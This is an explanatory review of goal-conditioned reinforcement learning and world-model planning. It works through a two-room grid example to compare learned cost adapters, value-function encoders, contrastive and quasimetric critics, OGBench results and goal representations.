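Faster prediction lets a planner search longer in the same amount of time. *Zhengrong* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company Beijing Freedo Technology, describes a world model that predicts the embedding at a chosen later time directly, without stepping through the times in between. The model adds up the effects of each change in the action sequence, with each effect starting when the change occurs. A search with 30 rounds of refitting took 74 to 87 milliseconds, compared with about 550 for LeWorldModel, a small world model that predicts step by step. The company made these measurements itself, on simulated tasks. The planner still scores candidates by their final distance from the goal, so it would also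 fail when reaching the goal requires a long enough detour.

The temporal distance in the last column of the table would make a much better score because it falls with every move along the route. An agent can also learn this distance from experience. Setting the doorway as a subgoal would also help.

### Changing only the score

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) tests in two environments whether a better score alone can fix this failure. DotWall closely resembles the grid because a ball has to pass through a doorway in a wall to reach the other room. In PointMaze, the ball moves through a U-shaped corridor. The researchers used I-JEPA, a general-purpose image encoder, and trained a world model for each environment.

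Before changing anything, the researchers tested the score without the world model. They placed the ball at each legal position, encoded the resulting picture and measured its distance from the goal embedding. Near the goal, a smaller distance usually meant real progress. Farther away, a position across the wall could have a small distance because its picture resembled the goal image. Distances between DINOv2 embeddings also didn't always match the order of positions by legal route length, so the problem wasn't limited to one encoder.

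Their remedy is an adapter, a small network that changes the embeddings only when the planner calculates the cost:

C(a₁, …, a_H) = average squared difference between A(ẑ_H) and A(z_g)

The adapter A returns its input unchanged at the start of training, so the planner begins with the ordinary cost. The encoder and the world model stay frozen throughout.

The adapter learns from the order of events in successful runs. If the ball eventually reached the goal, a later observation should usually have a lower cost than an earlier one. For each such pair, the training loss is:

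loss = max(0, m + C_later − C_earlier)

Suppose the margin m, a small positive number, is 0.1 and the adapter starts from straight-line distance in the grid. The loss for the first two cells of the successful route is 0.1 + 2.24 − 2 = 0.34, so training pushes the cost of (2,2) below that of (2,3). For the step from (4,1) to (4,2), the loss is max(0, 0.1 + 1 − 2) = 0, so nothing needs to change.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos obtained successful runs by starting close to the goal. The grid example shows why this works. From the doorway at (3,1), a planner using straight-line distance reaches the goal with only one step of lookahead, because every remaining move on the route lowers the distance. From (2,2), the same planner moves up into the corner and stays there. In DotWall, they began with starting positions in a small square around each training goal, trained the adapter on the resulting runs,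 and then used the improved cost to plan from a larger square. They repeated this over eight squares and collected 6,121 runs, of which 5,721 succeeded.

The researchers also removed loops from successful runs, because an agent that leaves a place and comes back has made no progress. They used failed runs too, ranking the observations from each by how closely they resembled successful routes to the same goal. The training never used the length of the shortest legal route, but it did require a signal that the ball had reached the goal.

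For the final test, the researchers chose goals that had not been used to train the adapter. They ran each case twice, once with the original cost function and once with the adapter, keeping the start, goal, world model, planner settings and random seed the same.

| Test cases | Original cost | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| DotWall, goal in the same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
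| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| DotWall, wall across the direct path | 4 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| PointMaze, detour around the central wall | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

With the adapter, the planner solved every DotWall case it had solved without it, plus 22 more. In PointMaze, the success rate rose from 82% to 96%, with all of the gain coming from cases that required a detour. Only the scoring changed, so these results are strong evidence that the original planner had an adequate world model but a poor measure of progress.

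It is less clear whether the remedy would work in more complex environments. Both environments are simple, with a single ball moving in two dimensions, and each needed its own adapter. The method also needs starting positions around each goal, and the number required to cover the space grows quickly when more objects can move. A robot arranging ten blocks would have far more nearby starting positions to practise from than a ball in a room.

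Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and doorway without retraining the DotWall adapter. They then checked whether, in pairs of ball positions, the one with the shorter legal route had the lower cost. It did in 85.8% of pairs with the adapter, compared with 71.9% without it. For positions across the wall from the goal, the adapter raised the share from 48.5%, about chance, to 77.1%. They did not run the planner in these layouts, so it is unknown whether the better ordering leads to more successes there.

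An adapter is not always necessary. Zhou and colleagues reached 96% success in their own wall task with unmodified DINOv2 embeddings. Their environment, encoder and planner settings differed from the other study's, and neither study isolates which difference made the task easier.

### Making embedding distances reflect the task

A template can also mislead when no wall is involved. An embedding may contain the position of an object in a form that hardly affects distances. Imagine an embedding with two entries. The first records the brightness of the background and has a variance of 1, while the second records a block's position on a scale so small that its variance is 0.0001. The expected squared difference between two independent images is twice the variance, so brightness contributes 2 to the squared distance and position contributes 0.0002. A program could recover the position perfectly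 by multiplying the second entry by a suitable number. The planner does no such rescaling, so for practical purposes it compares brightness.

In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in LeWorldModel, which trains its encoder and predictor together. For pairs of images from a task where a robot moves a cube, they compared the distance between the embeddings with the distance between the actual states. The rank correlation was 0.00 for LeWorldModel and 0.46 for DINO-WM. In Push-T, it was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM. Yet across the tasks they studied, simple regression models could accurately predict most of the relevant state from LeWorldModel's embeddings.

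SCALE adds a penalty during training that is smallest when embedding distances and state distances correlate perfectly. It doesn't change the planner. Across five simulated tasks and two versions of the cross-entropy method, SCALE raised average success in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points. The largest gains came in a two-room navigation task, where success with the better of the two versions rose from 82.5% to 92.7%, still below DINO-WM's 98.2%.

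Hu and colleagues also trained a version that had to output the state but did not have to make distances reflect it. This version made the state easy to read and slightly beat SCALE in Push-T, where precise position and angle matter. It did worse than SCALE in the other four tasks, which supports the view that the planner needs information to be present and to affect the distance.

SCALE needs the true state during training. A simulator can easily supply it, but a real robot may need extra sensors. The choice of state distance also matters. If the state in the grid is just the agent's coordinates, an embedding that matched state distances perfectly would reproduce straight-line distance and fail at the wall in the same way.

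In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) start from the rule for a successful trial. In their block-stacking task, the robot's hand must end within 2 cm of its goal position and the block within 4 cm. When they estimated the hand's position from LeWorldModel's embeddings with a linear formula, the median error was 3.2 cm, so the embeddings are unlikely to separate a near miss from a success.

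The researchers therefore added a loss that penalises errors in reading the quantities in the success rule from the embeddings. The readout must work on both encoded and predicted embeddings, because the planner compares one with the other. After training, the researchers discard the readout and plan with the usual distance between embeddings. On the same 2,000 trials, applying this loss to both the hand and the block raised success at stacking from 30.1% to about 35.2%. Applying it to every quantity in the rule also raised success by 3.5 percentage points in Push-T and by 3.4 in a cube-moving task.

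The results depended on what the loss supervised. When a robot had to insert a coffee pod into a machine, supervising the pod alone added 3.9 points, but supervising both pod and hand made no significant difference. In stacking, supervising the hand reduced its error to 0.14 cm, but supervising the hand alone did not raise LeWorldModel's success rate. That fits Hu and colleagues' finding that readable information may have little influence on the planner's choice. Most of Hara and Suzuki's comparisons used one training run per model, so some differences between tasks may come from variation between runs. They also left out mazes and walls, and chose goals that a recorded demonstration had reached within 25 steps.

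### Making distance approximate a value function

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, address obstacles directly by training the encoder so that the distance to the goal embedding approximates the cost of getting there. The agent pays 1 for every step it spends away from the goal, with later costs counting for less. For a goal d steps away by the best route, the ideal distance is:

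1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1) = (1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

This distance is the negative of a goal-conditioned value function, which takes the goal as an input. In the grid, with γ at 0.9, the distance to the goal is 4.69 from the start and 4.10 from the cell below it. The first step of the detour now reduces the distance, so a planner with one step of lookahead would take it.

The encoder learns these distances by temporal-difference learning from recorded random movements. Random movements often take a roundabout route, so averaging over them would make goals seem farther away than they are. Destrade and colleagues reduce this bias by giving more weight to errors where the outcome was better than the estimate, which moves the estimates toward the best continuations in the data. With the weighting parameter at 0.9, for example, such an error counts nine times as much as an equally large error in the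 other direction.

Ordinary distance is the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two places often isn't. Dropping off a ledge may take one step, while climbing back takes twenty. The researchers therefore also tried a quasi-distance, which can differ by direction. They compared both versions with an encoder trained mainly to make its embeddings predictable, with an added term to keep them varied.

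| Training of the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value function, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value function, quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The quasi-distance gave the best result in all three settings, even in the wall environment, where travel takes equally long both ways. Destrade and colleagues suggest that the quasi-distance makes the network more expressive. With ordinary distance, the value-based encoder did worse than the prediction-based one in the maze, so a value function alone does not guarantee better planning. The quasi-distance's advantage over prediction in the maze was about seven of 80 test cases. When the researchers used the quasi-distance, training the encoder for both prediction and value lowered success in all three settings.

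Distant goals remain difficult partly because the recorded data contain few examples for any particular pair of states that are far apart. Discounting also makes the steps between them hard to tell apart. With γ at 0.9, moving one step closer changes the ideal distance by 0.59 when the goal is six steps away, but by only about 0.006 when it is fifty steps away. An error too small to matter near the goal can therefore cause an agent far from the goal to choose the wrong action.

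## Learning how far each state is from a goal

An agent can learn the temporal distance to its goal, which is the number of moves still needed. It can then act without a world model or a search through action sequences, because the learned estimate already accounts for what comes after the next move. In the two-room grid, the agent only has to compare four estimates, one for each move.

### Values with the goal as an input

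A goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g), estimates the return of an agent that starts in state s and tries to reach goal g. Q(s, a, g) estimates the same return if the agent first takes action a. For every goal, the agent receives a reward of 1 in the goal state, where the episode ends, and 0 everywhere else.

After each step from s to s′, the agent can correct its estimate for any goal g:

Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + α × (γV(s′, g) − Q(s, a, g))

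Here V(s′, g) is 1 if s′ is the goal, and otherwise the highest Q(s′, a′, g) among the actions a′ available in s′. This is the Q-learning rule with the goal as an extra input to every term. Researchers call it a Bellman update.

If actions have no random effects, the values that this rule settles on follow directly from the number of moves. The goal itself has a value of 1. A cell one move away has a value of γ × 1, and a cell two moves away has γ × γ. In general, a state d moves from the goal has a neighbour d − 1 moves away and none closer, so:

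V(s, g) = γ × γ^(d−1) = γ^d

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) inverts this relation to define temporal distance as the base-γ logarithm of V.

The earlier values for the grid counted the reward on the move that reaches the goal. Counting it in the goal state, one step later, multiplies every value by γ. The start, six moves away, is now worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531 instead of 0.59, and the goal has the highest value of any state. At the start, the four moves compare as follows:

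| Move | Next cell | Straight-line distance from there | Moves needed from there | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | (2,2) | 2.24 | 5 | 0.531 |
| Right, into the wall | (2,3) | 2.00 | 6 | 0.478 |
| Up, off the edge | (2,3) | 2.00 | 6 | 0.478 |
| Left | (1,3) | 3.00 | 7 | 0.430 |

Straight-line distance favours staying in place, while the learned value favours the detour.

The update works for any goal, whatever the agent was trying to reach. One move from (2,3) to (2,2) can correct the distance estimates for all 13 open cells as goals, and it counts as a success if the goal is (2,2). An agent that has never reached (4,3) therefore still learns something from every step. This is the basis of hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as though it had been the goal.

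### From one table to one network

In *Learning to Achieve Goals*, Leslie Kaelbling (1993) addressed this problem with DG-learning, an algorithm for agents whose goals change while they run. It transferred knowledge well between goals and beat ordinary Q-learning in a moderately large artificial environment with random outcomes. Kaelbling also showed how to apply relaxation, a technique from shortest-path algorithms that lowers the estimated distance between two places whenever a route through a third is shorter.

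For the grid, a table with an entry for every state, action and goal needs 13 × 4 × 13 = 676 entries, and doubling the number of cells would quadruple that. Horde, a system that Richard Sutton and colleagues described in 2011, instead ran many learners in parallel on one stream of experience. Each learner had its own general value function, which could estimate the return for one goal or predict some other signal. However, each new goal still required a new learner.

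*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection with a single function of state and goal. One of its training methods starts from a table of observed values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It finds a short vector for each row and each column so that the dot product of a state's vector and a goal's vector approximates the value in the table. Two networks then learn to produce these vectors, one from the state and the other from the goal. For a goal that was not in the table, the second network computes a vector, which the agent can combine with any state's vector to estimate that state's value.

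Schaul and colleagues showed that this can work for goals the system has never trained on. It depends on similar goals having similar values, which walls can prevent. From (2,3), the goal (1,3) is one move away, while (4,3) is two cells away in a straight line but takes six moves to reach because of the wall. A network trained only on goals in the left room would have little basis for predicting this detour.

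*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) tested this kind of generalisation in a grid with four rooms. The training goals were in three rooms and the test goals in the fourth, but the agent could start in any room, so it had already encountered the cells in the fourth. A version with separate vectors for states, goals and multi-step skills reached the new goals in close to the fewest possible steps. The original two-vector design did worse, and its results varied more. The test covered only three new goals, and the two-vector design also did poorly on familiar goals when it had to represent skills, so the comparison is limited evidence about how well each design generalises to new goals.

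### Successor representations and features

A value function combines information about where a policy leads with information about what is wanted there. In 1993, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed learning the first part separately. His successor representation, M(s, x), is the number of times an agent that starts in s and follows a fixed policy will visit state x, with later visits counting for less. The agent learns it with a temporal-difference rule in which visits take the place of rewards:

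M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α × (1 if s = x, otherwise 0, + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x))

To get the value of s for any reward, the agent multiplies M(s, x) by the reward at x and adds up the products over all states.

If the agent's policy is to take the shortest route to (4,3), then from the start, M is 1 for the start itself, 0.9 for (2,2), 0.81 for (2,1), 0.729 for the doorway, 0.656 for (4,1), 0.590 for (4,2) and 0.531 for the goal. If someone moves the reward to the doorway, the agent can calculate the new value of the start, 0.729, without any further attempts. But if the reward moves to (5,1), the calculation gives 0 because this policy never enters that cell, even though it is one move from the route. M also goes out of date when the environment changes. If someone removes the wall at (3,3), M still describes the detour until the agent learns from new experience.

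Keeping several policies reduces the first problem. If the agent also has a policy that goes to (5,3) by way of (5,1), that policy's entry for (5,1) is 0.59 from the start and 0.9 from (4,1). The agent can compare the policies for each new reward and follow the better one. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues developed in 2017, extend the idea to environments with too many states to list. They count features of states, such as whether a robot is holding a cup, and a new task is a set of weights on these features. The weights cannot express a goal that the features do not describe.

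*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) combines two ways of handling a new task. A universal value function interpolates between the tasks it was trained on, while successor features exploit the fact that only the reward changes between tasks and the environment stays the same. The combined method uses a network that takes a description of the policy as an input.

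### Contrastive learning

*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) shows that when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, an action's value, Q, is proportional to the probability that the agent will be at the goal at a future moment, with later moments counting for less. Any method for estimating probabilities can therefore be used to estimate Q.

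*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) learns how far each state is from a goal by training a classifier. Given a state, an action and a second state, the classifier predicts whether the second state came later in the same run or is a random one.

1. The algorithm draws a state s and an action a from the recorded runs.
2. It picks a later state g⁺ from the same run. The delay is random, and short delays are more likely. With γ at 0.9, the delay is one step 10% of the time, two steps 9% of the time, and so on.
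3. It picks another state g⁻ at random from all the recordings.
4. The critic, the usual name for the value network in actor-critic learning, turns the state and action into one embedding and the candidate goal into another. It multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, f.
5. Training adjusts the embeddings to reduce the loss:

loss = −log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) − log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

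The function σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability. The loss is small when the critic gives a high probability to the state that followed and a low one to the random state.

To see why this gives a value, suppose a particular cell makes up 6% of the states drawn after one action and 2% of the states drawn at random. When the critic sees that action with that cell, the pair is genuine three times out of four, so the best possible output is σ(f) = 0.75. The score is then log 3, or 1.10. If the cell makes up only 1% of the states after a second action, the best score is log 0.5, or −0.69. In general, the best score is:

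f(s, a, g) = log(p(g | s, a) / p(g))

Here p(g | s, a) is the chance of drawing g after taking action a in state s, and p(g) is the chance of drawing it at random. Because p(g) is the same for every action, it does not affect which action scores highest.

The critic learns without a reward and without building estimates on other estimates. It also handles random outcomes well. If an action leads to the goal once in ten tries and into a pit the other nine times, the failed tries supply pit states as later states, so the goal's share of later states stays at a tenth. Relabelling inside a temporal-difference update can lose this information. Schroecker and Isbell give the example of an agent beside a cliff that learns about its goal only from runs that reached it, so it underestimates the risk of falling and takes the short path along the edge.

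A weakness is that the critic evaluates the behaviour that produced the recordings, averaged over the goals the agent was pursuing at the time. An agent that keeps collecting runs can overcome this by improving its policy, recording new behaviour and retraining the critic. Even then, Eysenbach and colleagues could prove convergence only after adding a step that discards some training examples.

When an agent learns from fixed recordings, there is no new behaviour to evaluate. Suppose one set of recordings in the grid goes from the start to the doorway and stops, and another goes from the doorway to the goal. No single recording contains both the start and the goal, so the critic is trained on that pair only as a random combination and learns to give it a low score. Temporal-difference learning can join the two sets, which researchers call stitching. It learns a value of 0.9³ = 0.729 for the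 doorway from the second set, and uses the first set to carry that value back to the start.

### Quasimetric networks

The shortest route from the start to the goal cannot be longer than the shortest route to the doorway plus the shortest route from there to the goal. This is the triangle inequality, and it holds for any three states s, w and g:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

A quasimetric is a distance that is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality, but may differ between the two directions. Temporal distances have these properties. In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) use a network whose outputs form a quasimetric whatever its weights, so it does not have to learn the triangle inequality from data.

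Their method, QRL, trains this network to keep the distance across each recorded step to at most 1 while making random pairs of states as far apart as possible. If each cell of the grid were a bead, tied to its neighbours by strings of length 1, pulling the start and the goal apart would stretch the strings until the two beads were 6 apart, the length of the shortest route. The triangle inequality keeps the learned distance from exceeding 6, and training pushes it up to that limit. The six steps can come from different recordings, so stitching is part of the method.

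QRL treats every recorded step as one the agent can repeat at will, which is wrong when outcomes are random. For example, an action might reach the goal once in ten tries and otherwise drop the agent into a pit it can't escape. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action's true value is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, well below the 0.531 of a safe six-move route. But if the data include one successful try, QRL sets the distance to the goal to 1, which corresponds to a value of 0.9.

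When outcomes are random, temporal distance also reflects the chance of never reaching the goal. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in two steps half the time and never reaches it otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, V is 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. The logarithm then gives a distance of about 8.6 steps, even though the agent takes two steps whenever it succeeds.

Temporal-difference methods can have a similar bias when they learn from recordings. If the agent learns only V, the extra weight that Destrade and colleagues gave to better-than-expected outcomes also goes to outcomes that were merely lucky. With a weighting parameter of 0.9, the estimate for the one-in-ten gamble settles at 0.45, which is five times its true value and higher than the value of a safe route of eight moves. A common correction is to train Q and V together. Q averages over the random outcomes of each action, and only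 V, which compares actions, gives extra weight to the better actions.

### Extracting a policy

In the grid, the agent can calculate Q for all four moves and take the best. A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so designers usually train a second network, the policy, to produce a good action directly.

One approach passes the policy's proposed action through the critic and uses the gradient to adjust the policy toward actions that score higher. This works well when the agent can try the new actions and learn from the results. In offline learning, the policy may choose an action that never occurs in the recordings and that the critic overrates, and the agent can't try the action to discover the error. Many methods therefore add a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

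Advantage-weighted regression, which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2019, stays with the recorded actions altogether. The policy learns to imitate them, but some count for more than others:

loss = −average of [exp(A(s, a, g) / β) × log π(a | s, g)]

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. The advantage, A(s, a, g) = Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g), measures how much better the action is than what the agent can expect from that state. The designer chooses the temperature β, which sets how strongly the advantage matters.

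At the start of the grid, V is 0.531 and moving down has an advantage of 0. Bumping into the wall or the edge has an advantage of −0.053, and moving left has an advantage of −0.101. With β at 0.05, the weights are 1 for down, 0.35 for each bump and 0.13 for left. If the recordings contain the four moves equally often, the trained policy moves down 55% of the time. Lowering β to 0.01 raises this to 99%.

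The policy depends as much on the recorded moves as on the values. If only 1% of the recorded moves at the start go down and the rest are split evenly among the other three directions, the policy with β at 0.05 moves down less than 4% of the time. If no recorded moves there go down, the policy never learns to move down. A low temperature helps the policy learn good actions that are rare in the recordings, but it also lets a few examples dominate the training and makes the policy more sensitive to errors in Q, especially far from the goal.

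### OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches on fixed recordings. The benchmark has 85 datasets across eight types of simulated environment, including mazes, robot arms and a drawing task. Each task has five pairs of starts and goals, and the results for most tasks are averages over eight training runs.

The mazes come in versions that isolate the weaknesses described above. In the standard recordings, the agent travels between distant random places. In the stitching recordings, each run covers at most four cells, and the agent may have to join up to eight runs. A third version adds teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end.

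In the table, "weighted V" learns V alone with extra weight on good outcomes, and "weighted Q and V" adds the correction for chance. HIQL uses the same kind of value function as weighted V and adds a higher level that sets subgoals. The ant is a simulated four-legged robot, and the point is a dot that moves in two dimensions.

| Task | Weighted V | Weighted Q and V | Quasimetric | Contrastive | HIQL |
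|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large maze | 45% | 34% | 86% | 39% | 58% |
| Point, large maze, stitching | 12% | 31% | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Point, teleporters | 45% | 24% | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Ant, large maze | 16% | 34% | 75% | 83% | 91% |
| Ant, large maze, stitching | 18% | 7% | 18% | 11% | 67% |
| Ant, teleporters | 39% | 35% | 35% | 53% | 42% |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 5% | 4% | 0% | 84% | 53% |
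| Robot arm, one cube | 53% | 68% | 5% | 19% | 15% |

Results in the point mazes closely match the theory. The quasimetric network's success rate barely falls when it has to stitch, but it nearly always fails with teleporters. Contrastive learning's success rate drops to zero on stitching. With the ant, the quasimetric network's success rate falls from 75% to 18% when it has to stitch. The triangle inequality still holds there, but the network has to learn distances between whole body postures as well as places. It fails completely when its only input is images.

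The results in mazes with random teleporters are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues attribute the drops for HIQL and the quasimetric network to overly optimistic estimates based on lucky outcomes. Weighted V should have the same bias, yet its success rate was unchanged in the point maze and rose from 16% to 39% in the ant maze. The teleporters also create new routes through the maze, so chance may not explain all of the differences.

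### Deeper networks

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, asked whether contrastive learning improves with much larger networks. Most networks in this field have two to five layers, but theirs had up to 1,024. To keep such deep networks stable, they used established techniques, including shortcut connections that carry information past groups of layers. The agents collected their own experience in fast simulators, without demonstrations. The main measure was how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal.

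Networks of up to 64 layers raised this number over four-layer networks by a factor of two to five in tasks with a robot arm, more than 20 in long ant mazes, and more than 50 in tasks with a simulated human. The largest increases are partly due to how rarely the small networks succeeded. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in one ant maze and 64 in a maze for the simulated human. With 4 layers, the simulated human fell or threw itself toward the target, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

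In one of the mazes, as in the two-room grid, the agent must first move away from its goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places near the goal in a straight line, even across a wall, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor. Even with a suitable training objective, a network that is too small can therefore learn something close to straight-line distance.

Wang and colleagues tested whether deep networks learn better or only explore better by training a deep and a shallow network on experience that a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helped both learning and exploration, but a deep learner could not make up for experience that covered too little of the environment.

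Depth also helped with stitching. The researchers trained agents only on goals up to 3 units from the start and tested them on goals up to 6 units away. Agents with 4-layer networks reached only the nearest test goal, while those with 64-layer networks sometimes reached the farthest.

These gains did not carry over to offline learning. In preliminary tests on OGBench, the 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate. Depth did not help standard temporal-difference methods either, even when the agents collected their own experience.

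### Critics that score several actions at once

It is often hard to tell from a single action where an agent is going, especially if the recorded behaviour is noisy. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, August 2026) changes the contrastive critic so that it scores a sequence of actions, usually three, instead of one. The policy also produces three actions at a time. The rest of the training stays almost the same.

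Average success rose by a relative 31.7% on 18 offline robot-arm tasks and 93.1% on 11 tasks in which the agents collected their own experience. A plain average of the published success rates for the offline tasks rises from about 24% to 30%, which is a slightly smaller gain than the researchers reported using a different aggregation method. Most of the improvement came from noisy recordings. In puzzles where the arm presses buttons, average success rose from 9% to 34% with noisy recordings but barely changed with clean ones, going from 29% to 28%. Success fell on some individual tasks, including one with a single cube, where it dropped from 86% to 74%.

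To test whether the critic had improved, Korniak and colleagues measured how often it could identify, in a batch of candidates, the state that actually followed. Adding one action to the state raised its accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding 30 raised it by about 9.5. Yet the agent's success peaked at about 72% with five actions and fell almost to zero with 30. Success recovered to about 50% when they trained a five-action critic to reproduce the 30-action critic's scores and extracted a policy from the five-action critic. The 30-action critic had contained useful information, but the policy could not learn to produce such long sequences.

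Their baseline also gives reason for caution about the OGBench rankings. With a different policy network, a different extraction method and a lower discount factor, ordinary contrastive learning on single actions succeeded in 74% of trials on the one-cube task, up from 19% in the original benchmark. On a 16-button puzzle, its success rate rose from 0% to 58%. The critic was still trained with a contrastive objective, so much of the apparent weakness of the learned values may have come from how the agent turned them into actions.

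## What a goal representation must contain

Designers usually compress a goal before they pass it to the policy, for example from the 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64-pixel colour photograph to 256 or even 10. Compression helps if it removes the lighting and background, but hurts if it removes the position of a block the robot has to move. Three recent studies reach seemingly conflicting conclusions about which information must be kept.

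### Describing a goal by its distances

Park and colleagues, in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its temporal distance from every state. In the two-room grid, the description of (4,3) is a list of 13 numbers, one for each open cell. Part of the list looks like this, next to the same entries for a different goal, (5,1):

| From | To goal (4,3) | To goal (5,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start (2,3) | 6 | 5 |
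| (2,2) | 5 | 4 |
| Doorway (3,1) | 3 | 2 |
| (4,1) | 2 | 1 |
| (4,2) | 1 | 2 |
| (4,3) | 0 | 3 |
| (5,1) | 3 | 0 |

The goal's coordinates are not in its list. If a designer replaced the coordinates with photographs of the cells, the numbers in the list would stay the same, because they depend only on how the agent can move.

Park and colleagues prove two theorems about this list. The sufficiency theorem is that an agent with the list and its current state can act optimally for any goal. They prove it by constructing the policy. For each action, the agent looks up the distance d from the state the action leads to and calculates γ^d, averaging over the possible next states if the outcome is random. It then takes the action with the highest result. To do this, it has to know where each action leads. At the start of the grid, the agent uses the entries for the neighbouring cells and moves down,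 into the only one that is closer to the goal. The proof covers environments whose states and actions can be listed, and the researchers say it extends to continuous states with suitable changes.

By the noise-invariance theorem, two observations of the same underlying state have the same list. For example, the robot needs the same number of steps to reach an arrangement of blocks whether the arrangement is photographed in daylight or under a lamp, so the two photographs have identical lists. The theorem assumes that each observation comes from only one underlying state and that success depends only on that state. A photograph that could show any of several identical doors would violate the first assumption.

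A robot has far too many states for a complete list. The practical version therefore trains a value function like that of Schaul and colleagues, the dot product of a state embedding and a goal embedding:

V(s, g) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(g)

The goal embedding φ(g) then replaces the list. A separate policy, usually with its own value function, learns with φ(g) as its goal input.

### Results on 20 tasks

Park and colleagues tested this embedding on 20 tasks from OGBench, the collection of fixed recordings used in the comparisons above. The agent receives coordinates and joint angles in 13 tasks and images in the other seven. The table covers only the 13 tasks without images. "Unchanged" means that the policy receives the raw goal state.

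| Task | Learning method | Unchanged | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 tasks | Weighted V | 34% | 41% |
| Average of 13 tasks | Contrastive | 33% | 39% |
| Average of 13 tasks | Imitation | 20% | 23% |
| Robot arm, one cube | Weighted V | 52% | 89% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | Weighted V | 35% | 60% |
| Ant, large maze | Weighted V | 16% | 28% |
| Point, large maze | Weighted V | 52% | 46% |
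| Ant dribbling a ball | Weighted V | 47% | 31% |

The gains were largest on robot-arm tasks. With every learning method tested, the dual embedding also had the best or joint-best average of the five learned goal representations compared.

With images, success rose in both ant mazes, from 66% to 78% and from 26% to 40%, and changed little in three robot arm tasks. In two button puzzles it fell from 22% and 65% to zero. The average over the seven image tasks therefore drops from 38% to 30%, which does not fit the paper's claim of consistent improvement. Every other learned goal representation also failed on the puzzles. So did an agent that used no special goal representation but processed the current image and the goal image in separate networks. A version that stacked the two images and processed them together did not, so the failure probably comes from encoding the goal without reference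 to the current state.

An experiment with the puzzle Lights Out used exact distances. Pressing a button switches that button and its neighbours, and the goal is a given pattern of lights. The researchers described each pattern by its distances from 64 random patterns, and agents with this description learned faster and solved more puzzles. Both the original and new descriptions were unique to each pattern, so the distances added no information and only made the existing information easier to use. However, the researchers changed the descriptions of both the agent's current state and the goal, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

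### Goals with equal values and opposite actions

A goal representation trained to predict values can be useless for choosing actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right. If the agent is at 5, goals at 4 and 6 are both one step away and have the same value, but one requires a move left and the other a move right. If the representation is the distance |s − g| between the agent's position s and the goal g, the policy receives 1 in both cases, so its input doesn't indicate which way to move. The signed difference s − g is 1 for the goal at 4 and −1 for the goal at 6, which is enough to choose the correct move.

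Hyeon and colleagues call a representation action-sufficient if:

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

Here S is the current state, G the goal, Z the representation and A the best action. The expression on the left is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning G would reduce uncertainty about A when S and Z are already known. On the number line, with both goals equally likely, the distance leaves two equally likely actions, so learning the goal would remove one bit of uncertainty. The signed difference already determines the best action, so learning the goal would remove none. Value sufficiency is the same condition with the value V in place of A, and the distance satisfies it exactly.

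The missing information limits every policy that uses the representation. Hyeon and colleagues measure how far a policy's action probabilities are from the optimal ones, and prove that this error has two parts. The first depends on how well the policy uses Z, and more data or a larger network can reduce it. The second is exactly the missing information, I(A; G | S, Z), which training the policy cannot reduce once the representation is fixed.

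They then calculated both kinds of missing information in a small world where exact answers are possible. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to carry a red or a blue cube to a given cell, which gives 120,960 usable combinations of state and goal. Four of the representations they compared are:

| What the representation keeps | Missing action information | Missing value information |
|---|---|---|
| Relative positions of agent, cube and target | 0 | 0 |
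| Only the directions | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| Only the distances | 0.08 | 0 |
| Only the value | 0.23 | 0 |

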